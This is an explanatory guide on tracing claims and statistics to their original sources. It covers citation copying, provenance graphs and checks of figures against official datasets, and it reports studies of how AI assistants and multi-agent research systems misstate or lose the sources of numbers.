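| A report behind a paywall | Look for a press release, a summary or a library copy | The same, with a note that the report is not free to read |
| A figure that a relay worked out from someone else's data | Repeat the calculation | Credit the relay with the calculation and the originator with the data |

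A checker who can't access the 2014 report behind the figure of 121 emails a day could write, "The Radicati Group found, as reported by CIO magazine, that people sent and received an average of 121 business emails a day in 2014." Readers then know who did the research and which account of it the writer saw, so if CIO got the figure wrong, they know where to look for the mistake.

Citing the Radicati report directly would look more scholarly, but it would imply that the writer had read it. Researchers have long copied references to works they haven't read, and the typing errors in those references give some idea of how often.

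### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, examined misprints in citations of twelve famous physics papers. One of these, a 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 had a wrong volume, page number or year, but they contained only 45 different errors, one of which appeared 78 times. Two people will rarely make the same typing error by chance, so most of those who repeated an error must have copied the reference from another paper.

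If every distinct error came from someone who had consulted the original, and every repeat from someone who had copied, the share of citers who consulted it would be

*R ≈ D / T* = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%

where *D* is the number of distinct misprints and *T* the total number. Across all twelve papers there were 248 distinct misprints among 914, which gives 27%.

But people who copy a reference can also add errors of their own, so the two researchers built a model. Each new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. With probability *R* the citer takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations, the model predicts

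*D = N × M* and *T = N × M / (R + M − R × M)*

and solving these for *R* gives

*R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)*

For the 1973 paper, this is 22%. The formula assumes that the share of misprinted citations has stabilized, which takes a long time. Simulations without that assumption give 15%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed the same *R* for all twelve papers, the simulations gave a median of 18%, with a 95% probability that *R* is below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

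The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- *Identical errors come from copying.* Some misprints are likelier than others, such as two swapped digits. But to explain 78 identical errors out of 196, that one misprint would have to account for about 40% of all independent slips, which is hard to believe.
- *Each repeat is a separate act of copying.* Authors also repeat their own mistakes. Allowing for shared authors raised the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%.
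- *The database is accurate.* Of 88 misprinted citations that the researchers looked up, 16 were correct in the article, so the database had introduced the error.
- *Citers copy from a random earlier paper.* In practice, many may copy from the same popular review, and an error there would spread unusually far. Without the misprint that appeared 78 times, the simple estimate for the 1973 paper rises to 44/118, or 37%.
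- *The papers are typical.* All twelve were famous, and the simulated value of *R* for individual papers ranged from 10% to 49%. People are more likely to come across a little-cited paper directly. With that correction, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that about a third of citers consulted the original across the papers in one physics journal.

These objections don't overturn the evidence for widespread copying, but the range of 70% to 90% is too narrow for science as a whole. It also measures copied references, not unread papers, and someone can read a paper and then copy its details from a convenient list. The researchers' first report, *Read before you cite!*, blurred this difference by estimating that only about 20% of citers "read the original". By December 2002, a discussion on the technology site Slashdot was titled "Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite", which mentioned neither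 the model nor the single paper behind the claim.

Quotations lose accuracy in the same way. The sociologists Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega. Simkin and Roychowdhury report that Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that quoted the passage and cited Cole and Cole, and that six of them repeated all three distortions. Comparing those six papers with one another would not have revealed the distortions.

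### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong. Two independent sources are both wrong only 1% of the time, and they make the same mistake even less often. Ten pages that copied one source are all wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single page. For example, Italy's military intelligence agency first released forged documents about Iraq and uranium from Niger, and other agencies then used them to persuade their own governments, so the same documents could look like confirmation from several countries.

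A copy adds some evidence if its publisher checked the claim, for instance by repeating the calculation. Two originators may be less independent than they look. For example, surveys that draw on the same incomplete list of companies will all miss the companies that aren't on it.

Consider an invented answer that states, "The city's new tram carries more than 10,000 passengers a day." The answer links to a travel blog, and a search finds four more pages on the subject:

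| Page | Date | Figure per day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel blog | March 2026 | "over 11,000 passengers" | The newspaper |
| Newspaper | February 2025 | "11,200 passengers" | The tram company |
| Tram company's annual report | January 2025 | 11,200 boardings | Its own door sensors |
| City magazine | June 2025 | "fewer than 9,000 passengers" | The university |
| University report | May 2025 | 8,700 people | Its own passenger survey |

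The three pages that support the claim form one chain, from the blog through the newspaper to the tram company. The two that contradict it form another, from the magazine to the university. The tram company and the university collected separate data, so the claim has one independent source for it and one against it, although a vote among pages would accept it.

The checker now has to read both reports. The tram company counted boardings, so someone who changed trams was counted twice, while the university counted people. Both figures may well be right, and the newspaper made the mistake when it reported boardings as passengers. The answer should give both figures with their units and cite the two reports. If the university had taken the company's sensor data and adjusted it for changes between trams, both figures would come from the same data, and the second would not confirm the first.

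### Software that looks for the origin

Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020) formally defined this kind of chain as a *provenance graph* in *Who said it, and Why?*. Each point in the graph is a source together with a statement it made. Arrows lead from earlier statements to the later ones they influenced, and end at the claim under examination. Each arrow is labelled to show whether the later statement is identical to the earlier one, paraphrases it, follows from it, or was merely prompted by it. The graph cannot contain loops, but it can still represent the Casio circle, because Wikipedia's statements before and after the BBC article are separate points.

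Their example is the rumour that Facebook was about to charge its users. The fact-checking site Snopes had traced it to the fake-news site National Report. In one statement, National Report said only that Facebook "could cease to exist" unless it dealt with its rising costs. Later pages turned this into a plan to charge fees.

To build a graph, the software searches for sentences similar to the claim, identifies their sources from the surrounding text, and links different names for the same source, such as "NY Post" and nypost.com. The researchers tested the second step on 535 documents in which people had marked who held each opinion. The best version had 72% precision and 81% recall, for an F1 score of 0.76. Errors build up along a chain, so if the software picked the right source 72% of the time at each step, it would get three steps in a row right only about 37% of the time. The researchers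 did not score complete graphs against known histories, and they say they have not solved the problem.

The researchers tested whether counting originators instead of pages helps. For 495 questions from the site FactCheck.org, the software took the top ten Google results and counted them as votes on whether the claim was true. Voting was more accurate when the votes came from the sources at the start of the chains than when each article had one vote. But accuracy also improved when every source in the graph had a vote, independent or not, so part of the gain has another cause, apparently the splitting of articles into separate statements.

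A narrower task is to find the scientific paper behind a social media post. CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, set this task in 2025 for posts about Covid-19 that mention a study without linking to it. According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), the organisers collected 15,967 pairs of posts and studies. For each post, a system returns a ranked list of papers and scores 1 if the right one comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5, or 0 if it is not in the top five. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports an average score of 0.58, which means that the right paper came first for at most 58% of posts. That system placed 16th of 30, and a baseline that matches keywords averaged 0.43.

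The 2026 competition extended the task to English, German and French (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026). Some entrants had a language model reorder the candidate papers, as in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). The task is easier than tracing a claim on the open web, because every post refers to a paper and the systems choose from a fixed pool. It also ends after one step, so a system gets full marks for returning the paper even if the paper took the finding from an earlier study.

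Language models can also help with the second step of the manual procedure, reading a page for the names it credits. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 34 news stories containing 557 statements attributed to a source. The models had to find each statement, name and classify its source, and copy out any title given for the source and any explanation of why the source was in the story. They missed some statements and some types of source, and did worse on the explanations. The explanations matter for tracing because they often show whether a person saw an event or only heard about it. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

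In the most recent of these tests, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares automatic ways to check whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents can be traced to their source. Searching for the same value found almost every traceable number, but it also accepted 87% to 95% of those that came from the wrong source or from none, because the same digits turn up in many places. People who trace a figure by searching for it can be misled in the same way. A stricter checker that also compared the context approved 85 of 211 claims, and 78 of the 85 were traceable, a precision of 92%. This shortens the work, but a person still has to examine the other 126 claims.

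None of these tests measures whether a current research agent can trace a claim from the web to its originator. Today's agents search far better than the software of 2020, so the old scores are a poor guide to what they can do. The checker can still use an agent for the search, asking it for the oldest pages that contain the figure, with each page's date and the name it credits, and then open the pages in order.

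## Checking a number against the original data

After finding the originator's table, the checker has to check whether the number in it describes the same thing as the number in the answer. Matching digits can come from the wrong row, the wrong year or the wrong kind of price.

### What has to match besides the digits

The easiest way to do this is to write the claim out in full before looking at the table, with an entry for each of these items:

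| Item | What to ask | A typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What did the originator count or measure? | Gross debt given as net debt |
| Unit | Percent or percentage points? Thousands or millions? | A rise from 4% to 5% given as "1%" |
| Population | Whom or what does the figure cover? | A share of the labour force given as a share of all adults |
| Place | Which territory, within which boundaries? | A town before and after it merged with its neighbour |
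| Period | Which dates, and compared with when? | Growth over a year given as growth over a quarter |
| Price basis | Has the originator removed inflation? | Growth in current prices given as real growth |
| Seasonal adjustment | Has the originator removed the usual seasonal swings? | A normal December rise in sales given as a boom |
| Vintage | Which release does the figure come from? | A first estimate quoted after its revision |
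| Status | Measured, estimated or forecast? | A forecast given as a count, as with the 347.3 billion emails |

Many claims omit some of these details. For example, "GDP grew by 2%" doesn't specify a country, period or price basis. If the rest of the answer doesn't supply them, a checker can at most establish that some official figure matches.

A claim can also look complete and still allow two readings. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The question asks for the average number of students attending small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The correct answer is 13,755, which is the total for all such schools, averaged over the two years. A reader could easily mistake this for the average number of students per school, but that can't be right because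 the table defines these schools as having fewer than 101 students.

Definitions like that one are usually in notes or separate documentation, away from the numbers, and they can change between tables and between years. In the Dutch data, "green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another. Two municipalities can merge from one year to the next. In 2023, the office changed how it calculates electricity prices for the consumer price index. Someone who compares figures across such a change will see a rise or fall that partly reflects the new definition.

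### Rounding

A rounded number stands for a range. If *x* is the number in the answer and *u* is the unit it was rounded to, the original value should lie in

*x* − *u*/2 ≤ original value < *x* + *u*/2

For 4.7%, *u* is 0.1, so the range runs from 4.65% to 4.75%. A table value of 4.68% is consistent with the claim, but 4.76% is not. A value just outside the range is often the result of rounding twice. For example, 4.648% should round to 4.6%, but rounding it first to 4.65% and then again gives 4.7%.

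The test is useful when either of two similar series could be the source of a figure. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a presentation from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), includes a chatbot's debt figure of 117.1. The October 2024 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, its regular report of economic data and forecasts, lists 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's figure matches neither, even after rounding, but it falls between them, so a reader who vaguely remembers both would find it believable.

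The wording around a number affects whether it matches the source. If the original table has 4.68%, "4.7%" is acceptable rounding, but "more than 4.7%" is false. A figure with more decimal places than the original table is also a warning sign, because someone must have calculated it or taken it from a different dataset.

### Recalculating ratios and changes

If the answer gives a share, a ratio or a change, the checker should find the numbers it was made from and repeat the sum. A change between two percentages has two correct descriptions:

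*Fall in percentage points* = old − new

*Relative fall* = (old − new) ÷ old × 100%

The fall of about 42% that Onweller and colleagues report in supported claims, as agents searched more, looks different under the two formulas:

| | Up to 2 tool calls | Up to 150 tool calls | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.7% | 61.9 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 57.9% | 22.1 | 28% |
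| Average | 79.3% | 37.3% | 42.0 | 53% |

The reported 42% is the two models' average fall in percentage points. A reader who took it as a relative fall from 79.3% would expect 46% of claims to have support after the longest searches, but the actual average was 37.3%. The average fall also describes neither model well, because GPT-5.4's fall was nearly three times as large as Claude Opus 4.6's.

Rounding affects recalculated figures too. Someone who had only the rounded scores for GPT-5.4, 79% and 17%, would calculate a relative fall of 78% instead of 79%. The effect can be much larger when a change is small. Suppose a company reports, to the nearest thousand, that its staff grew from 62,000 to 65,000. The apparent growth is 4.8%, but the exact numbers could give anything from 3.2% to 6.5%. If the company states 5.6%, it probably used the exact numbers, and the checker has no reason to object.

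The numerator and denominator of a ratio have to cover the same people, place and period. For example, dividing this year's hospital visits by last year's population gives a rate that no health ministry published.

### UK GDP in 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) shows how many plausible answers one statistical question can have. On 4 and 5 June 2025, two data scientists asked nine online AI tools, and two models running without web access, for the percentage change in UK GDP for each quarter of 1973. They compared the answers with the series on the website of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the originator. These are the results for the tools that gave figures from the web, in percent:

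| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current series in 2025 | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Google's search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 and 3.4 | 3.7 and 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
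| Duck.ai | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Only two of the nine tools ever gave the current ONS figures. The other answers are wrong in different ways, some of which a checker can tell apart.

ChatGPT's four figures came from the ONS dataset it linked to, an older one that ended in 2018 but was still online. Its values for the first two quarters differ from the current ones by 0.1 percentage points. The Market Research Society concludes that the ONS revised the figures after 2018. Statistical offices do revise figures from many years ago, for example when they improve their methods. A checker who opened ChatGPT's link would have seen an official page that fully supported the answer, and its address differs from that of the current page only in the code at the end. Copilot's first answer may also have come from a superseded page, since its figures rise and fall with the ONS series but are 0.2 to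 0.4 points higher in every quarter.

Google's search summary may have answered a different question. "Percentage change" needs a starting point, and the prompt did not give one. The current ONS series allows several calculations, all of them correct:

| Percentage change | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous quarter | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| The same, annualised | 21.1 | 0.8 | −3.6 | −1.6 |
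| From the last quarter of 1972 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

An annualised rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. For the first quarter, it is 1.049⁴ − 1, or 21.1%. The United States, unlike the UK, normally reports GDP growth this way, so someone used to American figures could misread both countries' numbers.

The last row multiplies the quarterly changes together. By the fourth quarter, the result is the full-year growth from the last quarter of 1972 to the last quarter of 1973, which is 3.7%. Google's summary gave the same 3.7% as one of its two figures for that quarter. Its figures probably compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which would also explain why those for the first two quarters are so high. The answer is still flawed because it gives two conflicting values for each of the third and fourth quarters, but the checker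 now has reason to check the comparison period before concluding that the tool invented the numbers.

Growth for the whole of 1973 is different again, because it is the change from the 1972 average to the 1973 average. Growth in current prices would include inflation. Claude found the right ONS page but looked at the yearly data and declined to answer, perhaps because it saw no quarterly figures there.

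The figures from Perplexity, DeepSeek and Duck.ai match none of these calculations. Perplexity gave different numbers each time, as did Meta's Llama model, which had no web access. In four attempts, Llama put first-quarter growth at 0.5%, −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7%. Asking again is therefore an easy way to expose a guess, but it cannot confirm an answer, because a tool that finds the same outdated page each time will repeat the same outdated figure.

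Recalculating the percentage exposes an error in the written reasoning of a small DeepSeek model without web access. The model supposed that GDP had risen from £310 billion to £315 billion and called this a 5% increase, but the increase is 1.6%. The 5% would be right for growth since the first quarter, when the model had put GDP at £300 billion.

This was one question, asked a few times of tools that have since changed, so it is not reliable evidence of how often assistants get statistics wrong. It does show that checkers need more categories than right and wrong. *norregel* (2026), a test of how well models know dated amounts in Norwegian law, scores outdated values separately from wrong ones. It also separates wrong answers that match a later value from those that match no value the provision has ever had. A checker can do the same with statistics. ChatGPT's 5.0% is outdated and should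 be replaced with the current figure. Duck.ai's 0.6% has no known origin, which is a reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

### Figures that have been revised or discontinued

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compiles statistics from its mostly rich member countries, warned in July 2026 that AI systems have no built-in way to tell that a source has been revised, corrected or withdrawn. A figure can reach the reader without its reference period or a footnote about a revision, and a series that its publisher has abandoned can keep circulating as if the publisher still stood behind it. The OECD's evidence is about research papers rather than statistics. In a 2025 study, ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted articles 30 times each and mentioned the retraction in none of the 6,510 assessments. The OECD suggests that the same may happen with statistics, which is plausible, but the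 study did not test it.

Two pages on FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, show how easily it could happen. Both contain OECD data on the growth of real GDP in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and both give the unit as the growth rate from the previous period:

| | FRED's *National Accounts* | FRED's *Gross Domestic Product by Expenditure in Constant Prices* |
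|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Quarterly | Annual |
| Seasonally adjusted | Yes | No |
| Data from | 1962 to 2026 | 1962 to 2016 |
| Last updated | June 2026 | January 2018 |
| Discontinued | No | Yes |

The "previous period" is a quarter on one page and a year on the other. The older page has "discontinued" in its title, but an extract with only the dates and values would omit that word, so a 1967 figure from that page would look normal.

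A figure the model recalls from memory can be harder to diagnose because it may not match any release. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past US economic figures without letting it search. It recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the short-term swings in GDP growth. Its GDP figures tended to blend the first published value with later revisions, even when the prompt specified which one to give. If the first release was 2% and the revised figure is 3%, the model might answer 2.5%, which nobody published. The model is old, and one that searches has less need to rely on memory, but a number that falls between two releases is still a sign that nobody looked it up.

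### The IMF experiment

The IMF tested a request that sounds much easier than the 1973 question. According to Conversable Economist, an economics blog that quotes the paper, its researchers asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same prompt 25 times:

| Condition | Times entered | Correct |
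|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each time in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the report supplied | 5 | 14% |

The blog's account doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the scoring rule. The researchers must have scored something smaller than a whole table, most likely the individual growth rates, of which each table has 56 (seven countries and eight years). If they had marked each table right or wrong, ten tables could not have produced 34%, and five could not have produced 14%.

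Surprisingly, supplying the report didn't help. The difference between 14% and 17% isn't meaningful, because there were only five attempts in a single conversation, where a mistake in one table can carry over into the next. But if ChatGPT had read the right table in the report, the score should have been close to 100%. A checker therefore shouldn't trust a figure merely because the user uploaded the document that contains it.

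Some of the wrong values may have been outdated. Each edition of the *World Economic Outlook* revises earlier figures and contains forecasts for the most recent years. An assistant that found last spring's edition would give a forecast that the IMF had since changed, and an exact comparison would count it as an error, just like an invented number.

### Letting the database supply the number

Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, the IMF paper that reports the experiment, propose that a language model should never produce the number itself. In their system, also called StatGPT, a request goes through these steps:

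1. The user asks for a statistic in ordinary language.
2. The model works out the dataset, indicator, country and period, and writes a query with the database's codes for each.
3. Software sends the query to the official database.
4. The database returns the published figure.

Tebrake and colleagues say that the user receives the exact published figure every time. This protects strongly against invented numbers and copying errors, as long as the software shows the database's result directly. If a model then rewrites the result as a paragraph, the model can still mislabel the figure.

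The remaining danger is that a system returns an exact figure for the wrong indicator. Tebrake's presentation lists some of the indicators that a request for American growth and inflation could lead to, including two versions of the consumer price index, a price index for personal consumption and several price measures based on GDP. It also names about twenty places to look, including two separate IMF sources. Data Stewards, a site about data governance, points out in a commentary on the paper that poor descriptions of the data can lead a system to treat "inflation" as whichever indicator is handiest. The mistake is harder to notice because the number is genuine.

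*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often this happens. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using the live database of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It tried each question three times under each of four conditions, making 90 attempts per condition. An attempt counted as correct only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, form of the result, values and unit were all correct. The filters are the codes that select a country, an age group, a type of price and so on.

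| What the model had | Program ran | Fully correct | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset's codes and units | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, plus up to two retries with error messages | 100.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The same, plus up to two retries without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

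The description of the dataset made the clearest difference, cutting attempts with wrong filters from 39 to 4. But even in the best conditions, at least one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer without an error message, most often in the wrong form or with the wrong unit.

Retries helped less than the table suggests. Correct answers rose from 46 to 69, but only 14 of the retried attempts with error messages, and 10 of those without, ended up correct. The rest of the gain came from first attempts that happened to go better, although the model had received the same prompt. A retry began only when a program failed or its output had the wrong format, so a program that ran without errors but selected nominal instead of real GDP would not have triggered one.

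Some of the errors came from the instructions. In an earlier run, Necula did not tell the model exactly how to write units and rankings, and the score in the third condition was 23.4 points lower, partly because the marking rejected answers with the right figures. Users can guard against confusion over units by asking the assistant to write the unit out in words.

The Eurostat questions all named the dataset. Lageweg and colleagues instead made models search more than a thousand tables for each question. The best model, GPT 6, returned exactly the right result for 10% of the English questions, and the best rate in Dutch was 5%. Scores reached 0.62 out of 1 on a more forgiving measure, which gives credit for how close a query came to the right data, so the queries evidently often found part of that data without answering the question. Some of the questions involve totals, proportions or combinations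 of tables, so the rates for looking up a single value may be higher.

A user who knows which dataset contains the answer should therefore name it. Conversable Economist reports that the IMF paper similarly advises users of ordinary chatbots to start with the general subject, narrow it to one dataset, and only then ask for the figure. To check the result, the user should ask to see the query and translate each code into words. The current FRED series, for example, lists filters including "G7" for the area, "Q" for quarterly and "Y" for seasonally adjusted. Comparing these with the checklist takes a minute and will catch an error that the user could not see from the number alone.

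Connections between AI assistants and statistical databases are becoming more common. The World Bank's *AI for Data* programme is preparing the Bank's data for use by AI systems, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Independent developers build connections too. One of these, cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, lets an assistant search the IMF's databases, but its list of datasets leaves out past editions unless the assistant requests them. Someone who wants to verify a figure from the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* needs that edition's dataset, which a search with the default settings will not show.

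### Citing a dataset, a subset and a version

"Source: OECD" is not enough to find a number again. Silvello makes a similar point about large collections of facts, noting that citing Wikidata as a whole lumps together millions of separate statements. Readers often need a reference to a specific query and its result, and the source may have changed since then.

The current FRED series supplies almost everything that such a reference needs:

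| Part of the citation | Example |
|---|---|
| Originator | OECD |
| Dataset | National Accounts: GDP by Expenditure: Constant Prices: Gross Domestic Product, Total for G7 |
| Identifier | G7NAEXKP01GPSAQ |
| Subset | First quarter of 2026 |
| Query or filters | G7, quarterly, seasonally adjusted, growth rate from the previous period |
| Version | Last updated 15 June 2026 |
| Where the writer got it | FRED, with the date of retrieval |

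This order credits the OECD and still shows that FRED relayed the data. Most of these details would clutter a sentence, so the text can say "real GDP in the G7, according to the OECD" and leave the rest to the note or the link. Writers are most tempted to drop the version and the identifier, but the UK example shows why they should stay. Both ONS pages contain the same series, IHYQ, and only the dataset code (PN2 for the current figures, PGDP for the old ones) explains why one has 4.9% and the other 5.0%.

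Many databases replace old values with new ones. A writer who cites one of these databases should save the query result with its date, because later readers who follow the citation will find different numbers. If the writer calculated a figure from the data, the note should include the formula, so that readers can see that the 3.7% for 1973 is a product of four quarterly changes and won't look for it in the table.

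### Statistics that cannot be right

Sometimes a checker can reject a number without finding the original data, because the number contradicts other details in the same source. Surveys often come with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how far the result might be off because the researchers asked only a sample. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the width of the interval is roughly

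*3.92 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

where *p* is the share and *n* the number of people. If 49% of 2,400 customers stay with a company, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide. A report that gives 48.97% to 49.03%, a width of 0.06 points, would need a sample of more than ten million.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used figures like these to test whether language models notice. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates, for example of the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others. In some versions it described a sensible method and gave valid statistics, in others it described the same method with impossible statistics, and in others it gave no statistics. The model then had to give its own estimate, and the researchers calculated the weight it had put on the dissenting source:

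*weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenting estimate − average of the other sources)*

A weight of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one case the others averaged about 82% and the dissenter claimed 49%, with the impossible interval above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still settled on 52% to 55%, a weight of between 0.8 and 0.9.

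Across the experiment, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did, when they should have given it none. Yet when the models saw the claim about customers by itself and were told to review the statistics, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at spotting some other flaws, and no model recognised an impossibly small *p*-value (a measure used in significance tests) more than 23% of the time.

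Telling the models to think critically made no real difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact calculations to perform. They conclude that it produced general scepticism instead of discernment, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their own figures are more encouraging than that:

| Model | Weight on impossible statistics, before and after the checklist | Weight on valid statistics, before and after |
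|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

With the checklist, the gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics widened for every model. GPT-5.4 gave impossible statistics less than half the weight of valid ones, and the weight it gave valid ones hardly fell. The checklist was unrealistically good, since the researchers knew which flaw they had planted, and the smaller models still gave impossible statistics far too much weight. The test also used a workplace chat rather than a research report. Still, precise instructions seem to help the stronger models, while the vague request that many users would write, to "evaluate all sources critically",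 does not.

A user who wants an assistant to help check suspicious numbers should give it one source at a time, with the sample size and method, and ask which calculation fails. The user then has to repeat that calculation, because all six models criticised every claim they reviewed in isolation, including the valid ones, so an objection alone doesn't show that a claim is wrong.

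## Finding where a system lost the attribution, and repairing it

A reader who finds a wrong citation can correct only that answer. Someone who runs or builds the research agent can also read its logs, find the step where the agent lost the link between the claim and its source, and change that step so the error doesn't recur in the next report.

### One fact on its way to the report

Many research agents divide the work among several components, each run by a language model and also called an agent. A searcher retrieves pages and shortens them, and a researcher writes notes from the results of several searches. An orchestrator assigns the tasks and assembles the final report from the notes, and it may never receive the original pages.

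In this invented example, a user asks how much water a city loses through leaking pipes:

| Stage | Text | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Water company's annual report | Leaks took 18% of treated water in 2025, or 14% after meter corrections | – |
| Searcher's summary of three pages | The city loses 18% of its water to leaks | Three addresses below the summary, none tied to this sentence |
| Researcher's note | Leaks waste 18% of the city's water | A newspaper story from the same search |
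| Final report | Nearly a fifth of the city's water leaks away | None |

The log shows that the system first lost the attribution in the summary, which merged three pages, so the researcher had to guess which one the figure came from. The summary also dropped the 14%, and no later agent could recover it. Someone who sees only the final report will notice a missing citation and blame the last step, but copying the link from the note would lead readers to the newspaper instead of the water company.

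### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, automates this kind of tracing. Its method compares each agent's sentences with the text that the same agent received, which is much less work than comparing a final report with hundreds of web pages. The method assumes that the input is correct, so an agent that faithfully repeats an earlier mistake passes. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, applies four tests to each sentence:

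1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

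The test is simpler for extracts that a searcher copies word for word. It checks whether the full page supports the extract, because cutting out a passage can remove necessary context.

The researchers found all four errors in AI-Q, an open-source research agent from the chipmaker Nvidia:

- *Hallucination.* A researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling capacity in Google's cloud software, complete with commands that don't exist in the official documentation it cited.
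- *Uncited input reliance.* The orchestrator explained how certain models show which market data they focused on. The explanation came from a note without a source, but the report attached a journal article to it.
- *Uncited output.* A note reported that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings whatever their price, and linked to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The final report repeated the statement without the link.
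- *Insufficient citations.* A note put PwC's investment of $1 billion in AI at about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited contains the amount but not the percentage, which came from two other pages.

To find where an error in the final report began, the software first tests the orchestrator's sentence. If the sentence fails a test, the software identifies the orchestrator as the source of the error and stops. If it passes, the software tests the sentence from the agent that wrote the supporting passage. It repeats this process until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

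Graduate students checked the method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The software gave the same label as the students in 76% of cases, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because the sample was small. For 75% of the relevant sentences, it also agreed with them on the supporting passages, which the tracing follows from agent to agent. The students did not check the other two systems in the study. The method is good enough to show where errors concentrate, but a developer should read the log before acting on any single verdict.

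### Error rates in three open systems

The researchers applied the tests to the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research tasks. They used 20 English tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each. AI-Q gives its orchestrator a strong model, GPT-5.2, and its researcher a small open one. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the orchestrator and smaller versions for the rest, including a reporter that drafts the text. TrajectoryKit runs everything on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. These are the shares of sentences or extracts with an error:

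| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that shortened one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. Among the search agents, AI-Q's was the exception, and it was also the only one whose summaries merged several pages. The systems use different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that merging causes the errors. But it is consistent with Onweller and colleagues' explanation that support falls as agents search more because of information overload.

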